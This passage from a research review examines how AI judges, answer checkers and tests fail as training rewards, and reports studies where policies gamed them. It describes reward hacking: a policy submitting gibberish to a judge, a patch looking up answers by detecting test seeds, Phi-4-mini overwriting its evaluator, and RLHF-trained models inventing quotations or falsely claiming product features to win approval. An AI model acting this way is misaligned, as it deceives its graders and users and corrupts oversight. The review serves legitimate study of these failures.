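The judges graded model-written answers better than student-written ones, which is encouraging for training, where another model writes all the answers. Presentation does not seem to explain the difference. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly misgraded student answers in a standard style, and the judge still misgraded 89% of them by 2 points or more. They suggest that students' mistakes are more varied and less predictable to a language model. But the model-written answers came from small models imitating students, so the comparison does not show how well the judges would grade a strong model's mistakes.

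### Ranking answers to the same question

A benchmark usually pools answers to many questions, while GRPO compares answers to the same question. Pooling can make a useless judge look good. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. Suppose also that a judge recognizes which questions are easy, and gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with correctness. But all the answers to any one question get the same score, so GRPO would learn nothing from this judge.

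*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how large this effect is in practice. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Across all responses, the correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, as GRPO does with rewards, lowered the correlation to 0.27. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

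The reference scores measured general quality, not correctness. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 answers marked right or wrong. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within a problem. These two figures are closer than in the earlier analysis because most of the variation in correctness was between answers to the same problem, so a judge could gain less from recognizing easy problems. The judge still achieved only 30% of the possible improvement.

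More capable judges did better at both. The table shows five judges on 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

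Landesberg tested the case most like a GRPO group, several answers from a single model, on only 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The correlation was 0.70 overall but 0.29 within a prompt, and the judge achieved 2% of the possible improvement. The sample is too small to give precise estimates. None of these tests involved training, so they show how weak the signal is but not how training on it would affect a policy.

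This criticism largely does not apply to the results from Zhou and colleagues. Where possible, the researchers gave judges equal numbers of correct and wrong answers to the same problem, so a judge gained nothing from recognizing that a problem was easy. Pooled agreement scores from the proof benchmarks do not control for problem difficulty in this way.

Part of the weakness came from ties. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. Asking it to compare two responses directly almost eliminated ties, and its choices improved greatly. The evidence is mixed for larger groups. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare every pair among four responses, it chose worse than when it scored each one separately. Dekoninck and colleagues found the opposite when they had o4-mini write eight proofs of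 each problem and choose among them. Judging each proof separately raised the share of correct choices from 26% to 36%, and a tournament of paired comparisons raised it to 47%. Landesberg's test covered only 40 prompts, so the proof result is probably the better guide for mathematics.

### How far to trust a judge's stated confidence

A developer could ignore a judge's low-confidence verdicts if the judge's confidence tracks its accuracy. Landesberg asked a judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score. The intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time, so the judge was overconfident. Their width was still informative, because the judge's choices tended to be worse on prompts where it gave wide intervals. When the judge chose between two responses, asking it to state a probability also gave better-calibrated confidence (average error 0.12) than using the probabilities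 the model assigned to its own output (0.27).

This kind of overconfidence is easy to correct afterward by collecting some labeled answers, measuring how often answers at each stated confidence level are correct, and adjusting the scale to match. But an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores can't improve the ranking of answers to a single question. When Landesberg applied such corrections to the five judges, their overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but their choices did not improve.

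Correcting the scale is more useful for deciding which verdicts to discard. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have a judge grade factual answers from memory and keep only the verdicts above a confidence threshold. They use labeled answers to choose a threshold that will, with high probability, hold the error rate among kept verdicts below a chosen limit. To allow for luck in the sample, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate. If 15 of 500 kept verdicts were wrong, for example, they would treat the error rate as roughly 4.6% rather than the observed 3%. When the judge is not confident enough, it searches the web and tries again with a second threshold, and it abstains if it is still unsure.

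The method kept errors below the limit on several sets of factual questions and with judges of different sizes. Its guarantee applies only to answers that resemble the labeled ones, so during training a developer would have to keep labeling new answers and resetting the thresholds.

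## Audits of verifiable rewards

Researchers usually measure how often a judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with an answer key or a set of tests. They also train policies on those keys and tests to see what a better reward could achieve. But the programs that apply the keys and tests make mistakes too, and whether a program rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones depends largely on what it checks.

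### Programs that compare answers

An answer checker finds the final answer in a policy's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the known answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on one model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and one general-science dataset. They report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall (the TPR). They used GPT-4o to label each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the known answer, and these labels closely matched those of two human annotators (κ = 0.93).

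| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Average recall, mathematics | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.99 or higher | 0.93 | 0.47 |

High precision does not guarantee a low FPR, because precision also depends on how often the policy is right. If 80% of a policy's answers are correct and the checker accepts 93% of those, a precision of 0.99 corresponds to an FPR of about 4%. Gupta and Joshi report more direct evidence from MATH-500, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving it a J of 0.90. The AI grader that accepted 34% of wrong answers to the same problems had a J of 0.50.

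Many of the wrongly rejected answers match the key in meaning but are written differently, such as 45° instead of π/4. Huang and colleagues found that graders wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to compare.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a common checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. These wrongly rejected answers were only about a tenth of all the correct ones, because a model had written four answers to each of about 250,000 problems and the checker had accepted most of them. That fits the recall figures above. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation.

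Checkers can reject correct answers because of small formatting details. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a period, so every rejection was a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were the same software with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. Under that software's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. The results show that a reported accuracy can depend on settings that papers rarely mention. They don't predict a real policy's rejection rate, because a real policy would not produce all these variants equally often.

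One of Xin's checkers also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, but none when the correct number was smaller. A policy could hardly exploit this without nearly solving the problem.

Wrong rejections still harm training. If a checker rejects every correct answer in a group, GRPO learns nothing from that question. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker rejected every answer to 50% of the questions, while AI annotators rejected every answer to only 35%. Having a small model recheck rejected answers raised the trained policy's average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. With a similar backup, Huang and colleagues improved accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%.

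### Tests that accept wrong programs

Tests check a program only on the inputs that someone thought to include. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a task to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order. It passed all the original tests but failed a new one in which both lists were 6, 8, 1. The original benchmark had fewer than ten tests per task on average. When Liu and colleagues wrote 80 times as many, the largest drop in pass rates among 26 models was 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had.

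Tests for real software have the same weakness. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had an AI model attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs with tests for their fixes. On 11 tasks (22.4%), the model wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. A stronger model did so on 57.8% of tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5% from an earlier version of the audit. The revision compares each patch with the official fix, which ruled out three tasks where the attacking model had written the correct solution.

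A patch can behave differently from the official fix without being wrong. In only 4 of the 49 tasks, the first attacker's patch differed on an input that the bug report mentioned. An attack also measures what the tests would accept, not what a policy would write without being asked to cheat. To study what policies write without that request, Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. Other AI reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the labels. One patch skipped the exact case that the test examined. Another detected the random seeds in the tests and looked up the answers in a table.

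Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which this happened for at least 59.4% of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks. When Rajan had an AI model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, the official fix failed 61.9% of them. A developer who adds tests to catch wrong programs therefore has to run them on a correct program first.

### Training on leaky tests

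*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, in which false passes did not become more common, also measured how much they harmed the policy. The experiment's main questions and the limits for deciding them were preregistered (recorded before the data existed). The main comparison trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. Five runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. Five otherwise identical runs used about 105 extra tests per task instead.

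After 400 steps, the original tests had given 8.37 points more reward on the training tasks than the extra tests had. On new tasks, all graded with the extra tests, the policies trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the original tests. The upper confidence limit for that difference was 0.75 points, below the preregistered limit of 1.5. The weak tests inflated the reward but did little or no harm to the model's abilities.

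About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, both early and late in training. Some of these programs were correct but failed because the extra tests were faulty. An audit of all 2,821 cases classified 47.6% as wrong.

The 18 worst tasks accounted for about half of all false passes. A developer could have found these tasks before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In the experiment, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training.

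The result covers small models and short tasks, and with five runs per condition, the experiment could not reliably detect differences below 1.5 points. It is good evidence that leaky tests do not always ruin training, but it does not show that they are harmless for large coding agents.

### Why a judge's errors can do more damage

A gap in a test suite usually affects only one task. If the tests for one problem accept an unsorted list, a policy that exploits this gains nothing on the next problem. But the same phrase or confident tone may sway an AI judge on every question, so each question can reinforce the same habit.

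A program must also produce the right output on every test it faces, however well written its comments are, so it is hard to pass without solving much of the problem. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, whereas a judge may score a persuasive error higher than a correct answer. Equal rewards remove one reason for errors to spread, though the models of accepted errors showed that errors can still spread without it. In the leaky-test experiment, the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program as the trained ones, so training seems to have kept old mistakes rather than taught new ones.

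Huang and colleagues' training runs allow a more direct comparison between a rule-based checker and a model judge. In one run, the rule-based checker alone gave the reward. Another run added a small judge that could see the answer key and rechecked whatever the rules rejected. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned this judge, which improved its precision and recall on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 steps, the judge's rewards rose sharply while accuracy, as measured by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. Reward and accuracy did not diverge this way in the run with only the rule-based checker. The policy therefore exploited the judge even though the judge could see the answer key and had become more accurate on the fixed set before training.

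A different judge gave its verdicts without writing any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. This complicates the earlier finding that judges grade better when they reason first, because their reasoning may give a policy another way to mislead them.

Tests lose their advantage if the model being trained can change them. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Phi-4-mini, a small model, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

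### What a correct final answer leaves unchecked

Even a perfect answer checker does not check the reasoning before the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined how that reasoning changes when only the answer earns a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured its reasoning before and after.

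Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), shows whether the model uses what it writes. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens (the words or parts of words a model writes), make the model answer at once, and record the probability p(k) of the answer it originally gave. For reasoning with T tokens,

CIR = average over k of D(p(k), p(T))

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is already as sure of its answer after a few tokens as at the end, CIR is close to 0, and the rest of the reasoning made no difference.

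The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), shows whether a reader could get an answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the text and ask GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

Training generally raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In one matrix task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that skipped the intermediate matrices.

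Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning. On tasks with a high score on either measure, reasoning raised final accuracy by 18 points. The model had apparently stopped relying on written reasoning on tasks that didn't require it, which is less alarming than if it had learned to hide its real method.

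Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. SR can also be low for sound reasoning that refers to numbers in the question without repeating them. A low SR is still a problem for reference-free grading, because a judge without an answer key may have little besides the reasoning to check. Training on questions with known answers could therefore make a policy harder to grade on questions without them.

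Two remedies worked on these puzzles. Showing the model 64 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 across eight tasks where it had been close to zero. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also improved the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Formal proof checking checks the reasoning as well as the conclusion. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely, a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. A proof with a gap fails, however fluent it is. The reversed argument that most of the Loughborough students accepted would also fail, because it does not end with the theorem.

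Lean's kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express what was intended. If someone wants a theorem about all primes greater than 2 but mistakenly writes "all even primes greater than 2", any claim about those numbers is trivially true because none exist, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems. Some statements were empty in this way. Others were impossible to prove, so a policy could never earn a reward for them.

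Translation errors matter most when a model writes the formal statements. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that takes a policy's most common answer, translates it into Lean and looks for a proof. The method's precision was 84.5%, far below that of the answer checkers. Still, three models trained this way did about as well as when they were trained with an answer key. One averaged 35.40 with this method and 35.56 with the key.

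Formal checking now reaches major research problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, both with Lean versions. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. A mathematician who trusts Lean's kernel has to check only that the definitions and final statement express the intended theorem, which is much less work than checking the proof. Experts will gladly do this for a famous theorem, but a training run may need thousands of formal statements, and most of them won't be checked this way. Many other questions, such as why a company's sales fell, have no formal statement to prove.

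### Why random rewards improved some models

A reward that carries no information can also appear to work. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the theory of random errors predicts no improvement. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

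Researchers disagree about the cause, and Gupta and Joshi set out three explanations:

- Clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model, may favor habits the model already has. For this Qwen model, those include reasoning in the style of computer code, which may help it on mathematics problems.
- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
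- Stronger models may benefit in general. Supporters of this view calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and they report improvements in models outside the Qwen family.

The memorization evidence is the most direct, but it does not explain why random rewards would bring out what the model remembers. Random rewards also don't help every Qwen model. Random verdicts barely improved Qwen2.5-3B in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment.

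The dispute affects how to read other results. The finding that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated wrong rewards on 40% of its training questions also came from MATH-500, so some of that tolerance may reflect familiarity with the problems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If such a model improves when a judge grades it, only the gain beyond what random rewards achieve on the same problems is evidence for the judge.

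## Training experiments with people as the final judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative rhetoric affects how people judge AI debates about detective mysteries, but they had added the rhetoric themselves. A training experiment can show whether a model learns such methods on its own. In this kind of experiment, people grade the answers a model gives before and after the experimenter trains it on some reward.

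People cannot grade every answer in a training run, so developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collect a limited number of human ratings, train a reward model to imitate them, and use its scores as the reward. The policy may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which people might not make.

### Story questions and programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, the policy answered questions from QuALITY about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it had to write Python programs to solve problems from APPS. Both tasks had a good answer key. Several people working without a time limit had settled the answers to the QuALITY questions, and the APPS problems came with an average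 of 34 tests each.

The policies, which had 7 billion parameters, trained on three different rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for the story questions imitated people's ratings of arguments about such questions.
- A general reward model for the story questions imitated the preferences of Chatbot Arena users.
- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

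Wen and colleagues chose the programming reward after a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests. The reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at 0.49.

For the final grading, 35 experienced readers hired through the freelance website Upwork had three minutes for each question about a story. They could see the story, but it was several times too long to read in that time. Ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which model had written an answer. Wen and colleagues had already removed people who were careless or just agreed with the model, so these graders were probably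 better than typical ones.

### More approval without more correct answers

Training barely changed the share of correct answers, but people approved of more answers in all three settings.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | FPR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
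| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. In programming, the approval rate and the rate of wrong verdicts both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs.

On the stories, people wrongly judged more than half of the answers from the policy trained with the task-specific reward model. When half of all answers are correct, J equals 1 minus twice the rate of wrong verdicts. With the general reward model, close to half of the answers were correct, so by this formula J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04. If accuracy was similar with the task-specific reward model, J fell from about 0.14 to −0.17. In that case, training directly on those verdicts would have pushed the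 policy toward wrong answers.

The graders put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The rate of wrong verdicts rose for 71% and 76% of the graders in the two story settings and for 90% in programming, but the programming result came from only ten graders and just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

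Wen and colleagues also trained policies with rewards for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers so convincing.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

Both the original and the trained model invented evidence for wrong answers to the story questions, but the trained model's evidence was more convincing. One question asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals could do. The original model defended the wrong answer with general reasoning about publishers' costs. The trained model defended the same answer with supposed quotations that named researchers and gave figures for economic gains, and a grader cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained model was also more consistent, whereas the original sometimes began by defending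 one answer and ended by defending the other.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Graders struggled to follow them and relied more on tests, but some wrong programs passed every one of the three to five tests a grader wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

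The programming policy did not need to learn much about human psychology to do this, because its reward came from easy tests and people checked its programs the same way. Wen and colleagues built that similarity into the reward, so the experiment shows what happens when the reward and the final graders miss the same errors, but not how common that is.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Such detectors had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but on the new policies the detector did little better than chance.

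### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on these experiments and found serious problems in the code. They describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR. During training, both reward models for the story questions received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

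The policy also received very little of the story, because the code cut it off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened ones. When they reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even before reinforcement learning, the model had answered B 88.5% of the time. Giving the same letter every time is about 50% accurate on two-choice questions, and the policy can then raise its reward only by arguing better for the answer it has picked.

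Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the general reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To isolate the story's effect, they kept the new model and the reasoning but removed the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story accounts for most of the improvement. They also report that reward hacking did not return, but they define it as accuracy falling while the reward rises. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance would not count as reward hacking, even though that is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. This test therefore doesn't show that the newer model would avoid misleading people.

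The re-examination has other limits. It repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human grading, so nobody knows how often people would accept the wrong answers of the policy that reached 72%. It leaves the programming result mostly intact. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and the policy's programs could be at most 384 tokens long, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that policy to find out how much this mattered.

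According to their post, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real human graders also have limits on what they can see. They pointed to earlier experiments in which the human judges could not read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

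The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since people who rate chatbot answers often lack the documents or the time to check them. It is much weaker for the policy, because a grader's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer. The final graders also had the story, so they were better able to check answers than the reward model that was supposed to imitate people.

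The human results are still valid as measurements. People accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained, even though none of their own verdicts had been used as a reward. But the story experiments explain this differently than they first appeared to. A grader without the evidence rewarded plausible arguments, and the policy could produce little else. Once both had the evidence, the policy could earn the reward more easily by being right. Together, the two experiments are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but fairly good evidence that a reward model needs access to whatever would show an answer to be wrong.

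### When only the grader lacks the evidence

The policy in Wen and colleagues' story experiments could seldom have found the right answer, so those experiments leave open what happens when the policy has the correct information and the grader does not. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *RLHS*, using a shopping assistant. The assistant was given a table of prices and features for three products, including any features whose values were unknown. The customer could not see the features, so one who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask the assistant about it.

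A larger AI model played the customer and provided the feedback for training. One policy learned from ratings given right after the conversation and the purchase decision, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer found out whether the product met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one policy or the other. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether they had bought a suitable product. A separate utility score was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

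| Policy trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People's immediate ratings hardly distinguished the honest assistant from the other, which was much worse. The study did not include the untrained model, so it can't show how much of the difference arose because training on immediate ratings made the assistant worse. In simulations, though, utility fell steadily during that training while satisfaction rose.

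*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what such a policy told customers about the cheapest product. Before training, it claimed that the product had the requested feature in 11.8% of cases where the table showed that it didn't, and in 20.9% of cases where the table gave no value. After training on immediate satisfaction, these shares rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. An AI judge classified the claims, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the change. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggest that it had become little more confused about the products, but that what it told customers mostly no longer depended on the facts.

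This result supports part of Wen and colleagues' reply. A policy can learn to mislead a grader who lacks the evidence, even when the policy has the correct information. *RLHS* addressed this by showing the grader the outcome, but that works only if the outcome soon reveals whether the answer was good. If a policy wrongly explains why a company's sales fell, later events may never expose the error.

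### Correct answers that people struggle to check

Even training on a perfect answer key can make a model's work harder for people to grade. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic and rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy improved greatly, but the model wrote longer solutions and began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, many solutions were unintelligible even when the answer was right.

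Kirchner and colleagues measured how easily people could check these solutions. In their main study, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. After the researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, 15,983 verdicts remained. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less trained ones. Length may explain part of this increase, since a longer solution takes up more of the 45 seconds. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions from each model, so the increase did not come from a change in the model's accuracy.

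To keep solutions easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model called the verifier. Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the answer key and solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practiced two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

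The next verifier trained on the sneaky solutions that had fooled the previous one. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find errors that fooled the verifier, and people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often.

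OpenAI reports that its prover-verifier training improved accuracy half as much as training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions and 22.3% for their version of OpenAI's method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

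Surprisingly, training against a small model helps people, but the benefit depended on the verifier's size. Verifiers initially trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover worked similarly well. With a ten-thousandth of that computing power, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

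In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors from round to round, which suggests that errors selected to fool a small model can fool people too. This evidence is weak because only ten people took part, and they judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The pilot also tested a version that rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was correct, and people's accuracy did not improve significantly.

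Both the verifier and the prover were trained using known answers throughout, so the helpful prover's success does not show that a judge without reference answers can produce the same benefit. Where no answer key exists, a developer would have to hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions on questions with known answers would also write them on questions without. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

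## Training experiments with AI judges

Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key to train their verifier. Without one, a developer usually uses an existing model as the judge and trains the policy on its verdicts. Researchers have tried this on problems whose answers they knew but hid from the judge, so they could measure what the policy learned.

### Self-play on school arithmetic

Zhou used one small model, Qwen3-4B, as both policy and judge. In each round of training, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school arithmetic problems and scored them without the answer key. Zhou then paired answers the model had accepted with ones it had rejected for the same problem, and trained it to prefer the accepted ones. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems.

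The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed near 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, and J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. In a smaller test with five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy did not improve. The accepted wrong answers became shorter on average and were neatly laid out, so the policy had not just learned to write more.

When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the known solution, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth barely changed. This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, caused the inflation.

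Judges not used in the training also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers afterward. The share accepted rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. It rose only from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the new errors did not transfer equally well to every model family.

### How much the format mattered

The policy's accuracy was low because Zhou made it answer in a short format without its usual reasoning. The judge could solve 93% of these problems on its own and was instructed to solve each one independently, but it had at most 256 tokens for its verdict, which left little room to work out a solution.

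The short format also made it hard to earn the reward by answering correctly. Even training with the exact-match reward raised accuracy by only 3 points. Like the policy that had to answer questions about stories it could not read, this policy could gain much more reward by making its wrong answers convincing.

Zhou's other settings show what happened when the policy was right more often.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
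|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, short format, Qwen3-4B | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 91% |
| Arithmetic, short format, Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93% |
| Arithmetic, full reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54% |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions), Qwen3-4B | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

The small gap with full reasoning is only partly reassuring, because it comes from a single run and the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct, so there was no sign of reward hacking, but a policy that is right 89% of the time could gain little reward from hacking.

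The results also depended on the random seed. Zhou repeated the short-format experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, changing only the seed. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 65% to between 81% and 86% while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the acceptance rate did not rise, so a developer who did a single run could have concluded that the method was safe.

Best-of-n selection can have a similar effect without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and keep the one it rated highest. Of the selected programs, 29% worked, compared with 27% of randomly chosen ones, but the judge-truth gap grew from 20 points to 59. The gap also depended on the judge's instructions. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same programs, the gap was −11 points with strict instructions and +72 with lenient ones.

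### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang, whose judge accepted the wrong sum about the pictures, used separate models as policy and judge. Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations. The policies could write out their solutions. Each judge stayed fixed, and its score depended on how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No" as a one-word verdict.

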